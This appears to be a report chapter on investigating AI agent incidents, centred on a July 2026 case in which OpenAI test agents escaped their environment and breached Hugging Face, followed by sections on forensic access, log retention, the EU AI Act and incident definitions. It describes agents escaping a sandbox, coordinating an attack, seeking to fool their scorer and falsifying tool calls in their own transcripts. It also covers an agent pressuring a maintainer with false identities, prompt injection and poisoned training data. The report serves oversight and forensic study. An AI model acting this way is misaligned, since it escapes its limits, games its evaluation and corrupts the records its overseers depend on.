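Wijk and colleagues also had far too much to read, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. They searched the transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, using an estimated $400,000 in credits that OpenAI supplied. The AI agents doing the analysis produced well over a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. These agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which could make its conduct seem more reasonable. GPT-5.6 Sol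 had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that nobody could have done the work by hand in the time available.

The terms of access also affected the published report. METR took no payment apart from the credits, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. OpenAI allowed thirty quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the investigators' private report had contained more than a hundred. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew they might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators, and that this had influenced their judgements during drafting and redaction. They stood by their conclusions and said they had marked every important redaction.

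### What needed evidence from both sides

| Investigator | What it could see | What it counted | What it could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own platform logs; some of the agents' logs from the outside sandbox | About 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters | How the agents entered, what they ran and what data they reached |
| OpenAI | Artifactory and security records; transcripts; training history; files from the agents' outside storage account | 41 machines that ran the agents' code; 4 private repositories downloaded | How the agents left the test environment and how their behavior had developed |
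| Wijk and colleagues | The main message board; about 1,300 transcripts; conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | About 1,200 agents on the board, of which about 700 joined the attack; over 70,000 messages and files | How the agents coordinated and what reasons they gave |

Attributing the incident required information from both companies. Hugging Face knew what had happened to its systems but not whose model had done it, and OpenAI had a set of credentials but didn't know what the agents had done with them. Reconstructing the agents' complete route also required information from both. Hugging Face could trace the agents from the outside sandbox into its own systems, but it relied on OpenAI's public account for how they had escaped from the test environment.

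Only OpenAI's records could have shown how many attackers there were. Hugging Face generally wrote of "the agent", which was reasonable because it saw a stream of commands arriving through shared accounts and a shared base. Wijk and colleagues could see separate transcripts and counted roughly 700 agents. They could also see that one agent had sent hundreds of assignments to others, which the commands that reached Hugging Face would not necessarily have revealed.

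This helps to explain why Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's co-founder, asked for the agents' traces. His company could establish much of what the agents had done, but had to infer why they did it.

Other findings rest on one party's records. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected to ExploitGym or CyberGym, a related benchmark. OpenAI said the incident had not affected its own customers' data. Both statements may be accurate, but Wijk and colleagues did not test either. Other companies helped on a few points. Modal confirmed that the agents had not compromised its underlying platform, and JFrog, the developer of Artifactory, worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws the agents had used.

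### Where the accounts disagree

The investigators disagreed about the agents' goal. Hugging Face believed it was to steal the solutions to the agents' test, and OpenAI described the attack in similar terms. Wijk and colleagues concluded that it was mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked.

By their account, the agents had already worked out how to generate the "flag", a piece of data meant to prove that an agent has completed its task. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained improperly. They hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs at Hugging Face that would show how to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues understood that OpenAI had never implemented this check.

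Hugging Face's logs cannot settle the disagreement, because an agent might download a private benchmark file for either purpose. The agents' messages and reasoning favor the scorer explanation, which also fits their belief that many of their tasks had no legitimate solution. That explanation remains uncertain because a reasoning trace can omit what drove a choice, and Wijk and colleagues relied on AI to find many of the relevant passages. OpenAI also had the agents' reasoning but described their aim as finding solutions, so investigators with access to the reasoning can still disagree.

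The companies also give different times for what appears to be the same event. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face recorded the first command with full administrative control of an outside sandbox at 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI's table of events lists the first confirmed case, in the sandbox at Modal, at 11:34, more than seven hours later. The times may differ because OpenAI listed the earliest case it could confirm from incomplete transcripts. Wijk and colleagues had to estimate when individual actions happened because their transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. Matching by time alone would have been risky, and the credentials and account names were a much more reliable way to link the two sets of records.

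The findings differ more seriously on whether the agents altered the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their set, contained false tool calls. Some agents had broken out of their containers and replaced part of the software that carried out their commands, which let them appear to run one command while running another. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive.

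Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors read a different record from the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received. An outside investigator would need to know which record the graders and monitors read, and have a copy of it. The false calls that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not a human investigator. But Wijk and colleagues could not rule out subtler changes. The technique had a weakness, because an agent had to take visible steps to set it up. An investigator who finds those steps knows at what point to start distrusting the transcript, and can look for the same actions in Artifactory's records or the victim's logs.

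### Starting from test runs

All three investigations began with a known break-in. Investigators can also begin with a collection of test runs and look for unreported misconduct. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reviewed 122 runs and identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them.

This provides a denominator, which the Hugging Face investigations largely lack. The Institute found unsanctioned actions in 8% of the runs. The nearest equivalent for the July intrusion is that about 1,200 of the "tens of thousands" of agents OpenAI launched joined the message board. But even if the Institute's 122 runs were a random sample of similar tests, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 14%. The figure also depends on what reviewers count as unsanctioned, and on whether they count actions or runs, since at least one run must have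 contained more than one of the 19 actions.

Anthropic used a different method, searching through records of its own evaluations. Axios reported that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, both Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that Anthropic's models had broken into the three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April.

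A retrospective search can cover far more runs than people could read and can uncover events that are months old, but it finds only what the search describes, and only in records the developer has kept. The search terms matter a lot. A broader search produced about four times as many transcripts as OpenAI's first selection for Wijk and colleagues. The number of runs searched also matters, because three breaches in 300 runs would suggest a common problem, while three in 300,000 would suggest a rare one that still had serious consequences.

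Investigators could combine the two methods by searching all their records for obvious signs of trouble, then reading a random sample of the runs that the search did not select. If the sample contained further incidents, they could estimate how many the search had missed.

### How far the cases apply to ordinary use

The July intrusion shows that two companies can link their records without a common format, that agents can falsify parts of their own transcripts, and that a hosted model may refuse to help in an investigation. A single case, however well documented, cannot show how often agents cause harm or what usually goes wrong when they do. The public knows about these cases because a victim or a developer chose to disclose them, and companies may be more likely to disclose an incident that someone else has already noticed.

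The setting was also unusual, because OpenAI had removed safeguards to measure what its models could do and had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and harness from its commercial products could reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. These tests were preliminary, used the same benchmark, and were run by the company that sells the products. They still give a reason not to apply rates from testing to agents that answer customers or manage files.

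The evidence was better than most investigators could expect. OpenAI had built the model, ran the harness and kept the full reasoning, and it could make nine researchers available to answer questions. The company in the support-agent example rents its model from another firm and may have only a log of tool calls. It would also have much less money and fewer staff to investigate its single export. But it would have one agent to follow instead of 700, so people could probably read the whole record themselves.

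Delangue later called for a reporting standard. Without one, each organisation in the July case decided for itself what to count and publish. Hugging Face counted actions, OpenAI counted affected machines, and Wijk and colleagues counted agents and messages. As a result, readers cannot tell from the published totals how many of the 17,600 actions any one of the 700 agents took.

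## Who can reach the evidence

In the July 2026 intrusion, OpenAI could read the agents' reasoning but Hugging Face could not, so the two companies could answer different questions about the same event. In August 2026, Dehghantanha and Homayoun published a process model built around this kind of difference. They argue that the type of AI system determines what evidence exists, and that investigators can collect, preserve, analyze and report only as much of it as their access allows.

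### Three levels of access

An investigator with white-box access has the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and the model computes with), its training data and the records of how the developer trained it. With grey-box access, the investigator has records of the model in use, such as logs, prompts, tool calls and the store of documents it can retrieve, but not the weights or training data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider this the most common level of access in practice, and the company in the support-agent example would have it. With black-box access, the investigator sees only what went in, what came out and when.

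These levels describe the evidence a person has, regardless of their job, and real cases often mix levels. An investigator may have the weights but not the training data, or the logs but not the standing instructions.

The model covers four phases at each of the three levels: collection, preservation, analysis and reporting. These are the phases of NIST's 2006 forensic guide, except that preservation replaces examination. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use their invented case of the financial assistant to show how access affects each phase. An advisory firm uses an assistant supplied by another company. Over several weeks the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually it makes an unauthorised transaction. Three parties investigate.

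| Phase | Advisory firm (grey-box) | Model provider (white-box) | Regulator (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Logs, prompts, client conversations, retrieval store, tool calls, records of policy checks | The same kinds of record, plus the weights, fine-tuning data and training settings | Reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over |
| Preservation | Copies the retrieval store as it stands; exports records with digital fingerprints and timestamps | Copies and signs the weights and fine-tuning data | Saves transcripts and the reported version name, then learns that the model has since changed |
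| Analysis | Finds that the suspect document does not reproduce the behavior by itself, and that the policy checks ran as configured | Links the behavior to poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data | Shows that the harmful behavior is systematic, but cannot tell whether it came from the model or its inputs |
| Confidence in the conclusion | Medium | High | Low |

The provider can use data attribution methods to estimate which examples in a model's fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts it to a particular job, contributed most to an output. The firm can only rule out causes in its own part of the system, so it can't explain what happened inside the model. The regulator has to work with a surrogate, a model built to imitate the original's observed behavior, and anything it finds there might be a quirk of the imitation.

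In the final phase, the firm files an incident report that combines its own findings with the provider's and grades each claim separately. Separate grades are useful because a reader can see that the claim about poisoned training data relies on evidence the firm never held.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun's grades depend partly on the case they chose. The fault lay in the training data, which is where white-box access helps most. If a client's message had contained a planted instruction, the firm's saved context would probably have been more useful than the weights. They also grade the externally observed behavior as low confidence because the model has since changed. But if the transcripts are authentic, they still establish that the assistant recommended the product, even though the update makes it harder to find out why.

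White-box access does not guarantee an answer either. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that the methods for looking inside large models are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of an update OpenAI released in April 2025 that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Although OpenAI had every record of its own training, it could say only that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined badly.

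The party with the best access to the evidence may also be at fault. In the invented case, the provider blames its own fine-tuning data, which makes the finding more credible. If it had cleared itself, neither the firm nor the regulator could have checked the finding.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun's workflow is still untested on real investigations, so there is no evidence that investigators who follow it reach better conclusions than those who don't.

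### What disappears first

Whatever their access, investigators have to decide what to collect first. The usual order of volatility comes from RFC 3227, a guide to collecting evidence from internet systems. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a separate order for AI systems, from the shortest-lived evidence to the longest:

1. The working memory of the chips running the model, which the next request may overwrite. Recovering it is "largely aspirational" with current tools.
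2. The assembled context, which survives only if someone logs or intercepts it.
3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit, which an investigator can recover only if a capture was already running.
4. The ordinary memory of the machine that runs the harness. Existing forensic tools can copy it but cannot yet interpret much of what the agent's software keeps there.
5. Logs of requests and responses, which are usually easy to recover if they exist.
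6. The retrieval store, which changes whenever someone adds, removes or re-indexes a document.
7. Saved records of the agent's actions, and its accumulated memory.
8. The model's weights.
9. The training data and the history of how the developer produced the model.

The company affected by an incident can usually reach the evidence at the top of this list most easily, but only if it switched on recording beforehand. The evidence at the bottom lasts for years and may best explain a poisoned or faulty model, but it usually stays with the developer. A company therefore needs to keep its own logs of the short-lived evidence and arrange in advance to ask for the rest.

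The order is a rough guide because software settings can change it. Saved agent records are seventh, for example, but OpenClaw's short-lived subagent entries could disappear while an investigator was copying the retrieval store. It is safer to check the system's deletion settings before deciding where to start.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun's matrix also has gaps, most of them in the black-box column. The most important is the lack of what they call model version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped record that ties an output to the exact model version, settings, retrieved material and serving conditions that produced it. Without one, the regulator in the financial case can only test the model the provider currently runs. A provider could issue such a record without revealing the weights, but outsiders would still have to trust the provider unless they could verify the record independently.

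Investigators also have no standard procedure for asking a provider for evidence, and no agreed way to express how far a finding from a surrogate model applies to the original. They have not settled how to maintain a chain of custody for evidence that keeps changing, such as an agent's memory, particularly when several organisations hold parts of it.

### What developers and deployers should keep

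Dehghantanha and Homayoun start from the evidence an investigator can reach. Ezell and colleagues instead list the possible causes of an incident and work back to the records that would distinguish between them. They borrow from aviation accident investigation, where analysts look for a chain of causes from an organisation's practices to an individual's mistake.

Ezell and colleagues propose three kinds of cause for incidents involving AI agents. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, and contextual factors come from the task, tools and information it had at the time. Cognitive errors are observable failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. Ezell and colleagues use this label without claiming that agents think as people do. A single prompt injection can involve all three if the harness fails to filter its inputs, a web page contains planted text, and the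 agent treats that text as an instruction.

They recommend that every incident report include some information, and that developers (who build the agent) and deployers (who put it to use) keep other information for investigators who ask.

| Type of information | Include in the incident report | Keep and provide on request |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | A redacted log, or the relevant parts that are not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs for the model and every other component, with times, anonymised user and session identifiers, and location |
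| System documentation and access | The exact model and system version, links to public documentation, and non-sensitive settings such as randomness | Training methods and data, test results, and a log of changes in each version; in severe cases, access to the system itself |
| Tools | Each tool's name, version, abilities, instructions and access requirements, and the user data it collects | The agent's actual requests and the replies; how it gained access; errors; the tool's state before, during and after use |

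Logging each component separately would help in the support-agent case, because the investigator could see whether a filter missed the planted text or the harness passed it on after the filter had flagged it. The record of a tool's state covers things that can be missing from an agent's own log. For example, the log of an agent that operates a web browser may consist of screenshots, which would not show that the user had agreed to share data in an earlier session.

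Change logs matter because a small edit can alter behavior without any change to the weights. In May 2025, according to xAI, somebody modified the standing instructions of its Grok chatbot, which then began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. An investigator with only the model's weights could not have found that cause.

Ezell and colleagues also apply their framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that security researchers reported and Microsoft fixed. An outsider could send an email with hidden instructions and get the assistant to reveal confidential data, without the recipient doing anything. Ezell and colleagues could tell from the public advisories that Copilot's filters had stopped neither the incoming instructions nor the outgoing data. They could not tell whether the model had mistaken the instructions for a user's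 request or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Those failures need different fixes, so outsiders could not judge whether Microsoft's was adequate.

To find out, they would want the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the reasoning and the history of the fix. The example is good evidence that public information is too limited. It doesn't show that having everything on the list would be enough, because nobody outside Microsoft has tried to investigate this incident with it.

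### How long records last

Companies can provide records on request only if the records still exist. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies store complete activity logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation begins. They cite Anthropic, whose policy as of May 2025 was to keep business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, or for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. They also suggest storing logs for longer from the outset when the use is riskier, such as when an agent makes purchases, helps with financial decisions or encounters material about weapons.

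In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both offered approved customers "zero data retention" agreements, under which the provider stores none of the customer's data unless the law requires it. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible under these agreements, but say providers could reduce some kinds of incident, particularly misuse, by being strict about who qualifies.

Vetting customers is only a partial answer, because it doesn't stop an outsider from planting text in a customer's support tickets, and an honest customer's agent can still malfunction. A better safeguard is for the customer to keep its own copy of everything its harness sends and receives, which it can do even if the provider retains nothing. A provider could make this a condition of the agreement. Even then, neither side can recover the model's full reasoning if the provider returns only a summary and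 deletes the original.

### Contracts, secrets and lawyers

Even when the records exist, the people who need them may have no right to see them. In the support-agent case, the company's access to the provider's records depends largely on its contract. A useful contract would state how long the provider keeps each type of record, how quickly it must freeze them after a request, and whether it must announce changes to the model. A large customer may be able to negotiate these terms, but a small one will probably have to accept the provider's standard terms. The storage service that delivered the file has no contract with the model provider.

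Providers also have trade secrets to protect. Standing instructions, harness code, weights and training data can be valuable to a competitor, and a detailed account of a safety filter would help the next attacker. Ezell and colleagues propose letting investigators work on the developer's premises or through a restricted interface instead of giving them copies. OpenAI let the outside team that studied the July intrusion work on its premises.

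Legal privilege can restrict access further. It protects confidential communications between a client and its lawyers, and in some countries it extends to documents prepared for a lawsuit. Companies that expect to be sued therefore often have their lawyers commission the investigation. In US law, privilege generally doesn't cover the underlying facts, so a court can still order a company to produce a log that its harness recorded before lawyers were involved. But the analyst's timeline and conclusions may stay private, which is a serious loss to the other side in an agent incident, because a long transcript is hard to interpret without knowing how the harness works.

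Privacy law and confidentiality agreements limit who may read the logs, even inside the organisation that holds them. Ezell and colleagues add that companies are unsure what liability they take on by documenting an incident and sharing the details, which discourages them from doing either. The researchers also note that if only regulators see the full record, people without the technical expertise may end up analysing it, and the public may never learn the result.

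### Whether to keep full prompts and outputs

One reason to keep everything is that an agent's context is difficult to rebuild later. Another is that a company cannot tell in advance which detail will matter, as the file number did in the support-agent example. A complete record can also clear an agent, or the firm that supplied it, by showing that an employee gave the instruction.

But a complete record of an incident can include medical details, passwords and other companies' secrets. Many of the people it mentions never dealt with the agent directly. A company's lawyers may also see little benefit in storing evidence that someone could later use against the company.

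Keeping a full record of an agent's text can cost less than it seems, because the harness can save only what is new at each step. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens to its context. Saving the whole context every time would take 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 2.55 million tokens, while saving only the new material would take 100,000, about a twenty-fifth as much. An investigator can rebuild every context from this smaller record, provided the harness also records each time it shortens or summarises earlier material. Screenshots, audio and large files take up much more space.

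The strongest argument for keeping less is therefore privacy, and three compromises try to deal with it.

The simplest is redaction. If the company blacks out all personal details before releasing the support agent's log, the file number disappears from both the planted text and the tool call, along with the evidence that they matched. Replacing the number with the same code wherever it appears would preserve the match. But automatic redaction can miss a password in an unusual format, or remove a strange string of characters that was the attack. Redacting a copy for release is therefore reasonable, as long as the original is kept unredacted.

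Extendable retention, the policy that Ezell and colleagues favour, depends on someone noticing the problem in time. In the financial case, the assistant misbehaved for weeks before the unauthorised transaction. If the misbehaviour began 42 days before anyone raised the alarm and the firm kept logs for 30 days, the logs from the first 12 days would already be gone. Those logs would be the most likely to show how the problem started. Keeping logs longer for agents with access to money or customer files would help if the company classifies its agents correctly before an incident.

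Under staged release, the holder of the evidence first issues a short redacted report, then gives investigators fuller logs if they need them, and grants access to the system itself only in severe cases. This keeps most people's data private in most incidents. But short-lived evidence won't survive a long negotiation over the next stage, so the holder would have to preserve everything at the first stage, including material it may never release. Someone also has to decide when an incident is serious enough to move to the next stage, and if the holder decides, it has a reason to stop early.

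A workable arrangement would combine complete records under restricted access, a fixed deletion date that any credible report of harm suspends, and redacted copies for everyone except the investigators. A company can set most of this up alone, but it needs a contract or a law to make its suppliers do the same and to have an independent person decide whether records are released.

### What the EU AI Act requires

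The European Union's AI Act has rules on logs and on investigating incidents. They cover "high-risk" systems, which the Act identifies by their use. These are either stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, or systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that answers support tickets would probably fall outside both groups. The assistant in the financial case might too, since investment advice isn't a listed use, although assessing people's creditworthiness is.

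The Act's terms also differ from the technical literature's. Its "provider" is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A "deployer" is whoever uses the system in their work. A company that builds a high-risk agent on a model rented from another firm could be both the agent's provider and its deployer, and the firm supplying the model might be neither.

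| Article | Who must act | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems; 2 August 2028 for those in products |
| 19 | Providers | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months | Same dates |
| 26 | Deployers | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months; report serious incidents to the provider, then to the importer or distributor and the authorities | Same dates |
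| 73 | Providers | Report serious incidents to the authorities and investigate them | 2 August 2026, with the limits described below |

*Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires logs that help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, and let deployers monitor its operation. It specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who checked the result.

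The six-month minimum is much longer than 30 days, but it has limits. Providers have to keep only the logs "under their control", according to the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* page has the same condition for deployers, so a deployer doesn't have to preserve logs that only its model supplier holds. Both duties apply unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep their logs under their own sector's documentation rules.

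According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider has up to 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete. The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

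That last rule turns an old forensic principle into law, but it binds the provider of the high-risk system. If the provider rents its model from a supplier, the article does not clearly stop the supplier from updating it in the meantime. Ezell and colleagues point out that suppliers of models with "systemic risk" have their own duty to report serious incidents. A 2025 draft of the code of practice for those suppliers called for a root cause analysis, but the EU had not described how to conduct one or what information to use.

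In July 2026, the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act and postponed some of its starting dates. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the postponement covers only Chapter III, which contains Articles 12, 19 and 26. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it kept the general starting date of 2 August 2026. Formally, the duty to investigate incidents began 16 months before the earliest duty to keep the logs an investigation would need.

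Article 73 may have little effect before then, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are also in the postponed chapter. EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces a transitional rule under which the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before Chapter III takes effect only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, that exempts most systems now in use from Article 73 as well. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

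### Why a duty to log is not enough

Two companies could both comply with Article 12 and still produce records that an investigator can't combine. One might save the full context and every argument of every tool call, and the other only the time and type of each event. The second company could argue that it has met the requirement if its log reveals risks well enough for the system's purpose. The Act leaves such details to technical standards, which are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus itself, cites this delay in its preamble as one reason why complying had become harder than expected.

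In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the European Commission proposed a common form for incident reports and opened it for consultation. The form would make reports easier to compare, but an authority can't fill in a field if the log it needs was never kept.

The logging and reporting duties also do little for the victim. Under Articles 26 and 73, deployers give information to providers, and both give information to the authorities. None of the four articles entitles an injured outsider to see the logs. People can use data protection law to request their own personal data, but that would rarely include an agent's instructions or its other tool calls. A company in Hugging Face's position, attacked by agents it neither supplied nor used, would have to rely on cooperation from the agents' provider or deployer, a court order, or whatever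 an authority chose to publish.

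## How incidents are defined and what reports leave out

The EU AI Act requires reports only of "serious incidents". These are incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) points out that because the trigger is harm, an outsider can take control of an agent without causing a serious incident. EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw that could expose confidential data to an outsider, would count only if it had led to one of these results.

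Other definitions have different triggers and can put the same event in different categories. Craig Porter, an analyst at the research company Gartner, told a security conference in 2026 that the lack of a shared definition was one of three problems his company consistently sees, according to TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*.

### What counts as an incident

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, published a definition in 2024 that also depends on harm but sets a lower threshold. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or damage to property. If an event could plausibly lead to such harm but hasn't yet, it calls the event a hazard.

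The OECD has also developed a framework for reporting incidents, which ISO and the European standards body ETSI have considered building on. OECD's *When it comes to AI incidents* warns that security teams may not adopt the framework because it lacks the information they need. The article contrasts attacks with accidents, such as one in which a traffic camera misread the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate and officials fined an unrelated person. A report on a prompt injection is of little use unless it describes the attacker, a detail that does not apply to the camera error.

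An international standard, ISO/IEC 25870, currently titled *Artificial intelligence — Data elements for reporting AI system incidents*, is still in preparation. An earlier proposal, listed in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25870 Artificial intelligence*, had the broader title "Common reporting framework for AI incidents". The project entered the work programme on 7 July 2025, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/IEC AWI 25870*. ISO still listed it at that early stage in June 2026, although a working group had prepared a draft. *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, Garris's presentation at NIST's May 2026 workshop, described a narrow standard with a single ISO definition, limited to incidents related to harm.

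For federal agencies, US law defines an incident as an occurrence that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. The definition also covers violations of law, security policies or acceptable use policies, and imminent threats of such violations. NIST uses this definition in its guide to incident response. The definition does not require an attacker, although most guidance on cybersecurity incidents assumes there is one.

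In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a definition written for AI agents, as part of a set of voluntary practices for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies call these "SI agents" because the Trump administration's term for AI is "super intelligence", or SI.

According to a lawyers' summary in the National Law Review, an "SI control incident" happens when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that undermine the limits an operator set. Those limits can be explicit or implicit, but they must either define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. An "SI control near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

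The October definition doesn't require harm. In one of the UK AI Security Institute's 122 test runs, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the Institute found no resulting harm, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. The attempt would probably be a control incident under the October definition. Under the OECD's definition it would be a hazard at most, and the EU's definition would not cover it.

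The National Law Review distinguishes cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target, from control incidents, in which the AI system is the source. By these definitions, the July 2026 intrusion was both, a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face and a control incident at OpenAI.

MITRE ATLAS often appears alongside these definitions, but it classifies attack techniques. The catalogue, maintained by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes what attackers try to achieve against AI systems and how they do it. Its case studies include both real attacks and demonstrations by researchers. An analyst could use ATLAS to label the planted ticket as an indirect prompt injection, whether or not the agent obeyed it. The label would not show whether anyone was harmed, and ATLAS is of little use if there was no attacker.

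Some registries add that missing information. The *Agent Incident Registry*, run by the security vendor Enkrypt AI, links each entry to ATLAS and separates cases that harmed someone from researchers' demonstrations that an attack was possible. EchoLeak would belong with the demonstrations, and counting the two together would overstate the harm agents have done.

### Classifying the support-agent case

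The table applies each scheme to two versions of the support-agent case. In the first, the outsider's planted text caused the agent to export the customer file. In the second, the agent misread a ticket containing an ordinary complaint and sent the same file to the same place.

| Scheme | Planted text caused the export | The agent misread an ordinary complaint |
|---|---|---|
| US statutory incident | Yes: an outsider obtained the file without authority | Probably: the export exposed the file and may have broken company policy |
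| SI control incident | No: an outsider instructed the agent | Yes, if the export was significant and exceeded the agent's task |
| SI control near-miss | No, for the same reason | No, because the export went ahead; yes if someone had stopped it just in time |
| EU serious incident | Possibly, if the leak breached obligations that protect fundamental rights; the provider must report it only if the system is high-risk | The same |
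| OECD AI incident | Yes, if the leak harmed customers or violated their rights; otherwise perhaps a hazard | The same |
| ISO/IEC 25870 (in preparation) | Probably, if the leak caused harm | The same |
| MITRE ATLAS | Does not classify incidents; would label the injection and the theft of data | No attack to label |

Under the schemes that depend on harm, the answer is the same in both columns, because the customer loses the same file either way. Under the October definition, the answers are opposite. Even in the second column, the agencies may not have had this kind of agent in mind. CISA said the practices were particularly for unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The practices say only that they may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

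### Why a prompt injection counts as an instruction

Under the October text, an action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. An agent that obeys a planted instruction is therefore acting as instructed, even though the instruction came from an attacker. The agencies treat a model with an intentional backdoor, a hidden trigger for harmful behavior, the same way.

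The distinction is useful because the two causes call for different remedies. If an outsider planted the text, the company should look for other tickets from the same source, filter what the agent reads and restrict its export tool. If the agent exceeded its task unprompted, any other agent that uses the same model might do the same. Under the practices, operators should check similar agents for parallel failures, and the developer may have to change how it trains the model. A regulator would also learn more from separate counts, because a rise in a combined total could mean either that agents had become less reliable or that attackers had become more active.

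In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the definition leaves out agents that attackers have hijacked. He considers this a blind spot for organisations that deploy agents. His company has a commercial interest in those organisations, but the gap is real. The older guidance covers a hijacked agent when it is part of a cybersecurity incident, but unlike the October practices, it doesn't include specific instructions to save reasoning traces or rejected tool calls.

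The harder problem is that investigators may not know an incident's cause until they finish investigating. Minutes after the support agent's export, the company could not tell which column of the table applied.

A reasonable first classification can also turn out wrong. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's invented case of the financial assistant, the advisory firm might have reported the unauthorised transaction as a control incident before the provider found the poisoned training examples. If someone had planted those examples to create a backdoor, the agencies would treat the transaction as instructed.

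Hugging Face faced the opposite problem in July. Both of its early guesses about the model suggested an outside attacker. It had also reported the intrusion to the FBI before OpenAI notified Hugging Face on 20 July, according to Mondaq's *OpenAI's Second Agent Incident Expands The Conversation*. Before that notice, which came 11 days after the first action in Hugging Face's timeline, the company would have had little basis for calling the event a control incident.

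An event can also have both causes. Suppose the planted text asked for one customer's file and the agent exported the whole folder. It is unclear whether exporting the other files counts as instructed. A report that allows only one cause would hide one of the two problems the company has to fix.

The distinction still has some use, but companies shouldn't rely on it in the first hours. It would be safer to preserve evidence as though every unexplained action were a control incident, mark the cause as provisional, and correct it later. The classification also affects who receives the report. The practices refer companies to their existing legal duties for cybersecurity incidents, including any duty to tell CISA, and call for voluntary sharing of information about control incidents with centres at NIST and the National Security Agency.

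NIST may build a similar division into SP 800-61, its main incident-response guide. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering a Part A for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible Part B for harm from misuse, malfunction or other unintended actions. If the two parts gave different instructions for the first day of an incident, a responder would have to choose between them before knowing which applied.

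### What companies disclose

The lack of a shared definition makes public incidents hard to count. The TechRadar article says that between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions during training or evaluation. The article's own tally, which adds other documented cases, is probably over 80. Manifold Security, which sells security for AI agents, counted 59 incidents over a longer period, from July 2025 to September 2026.

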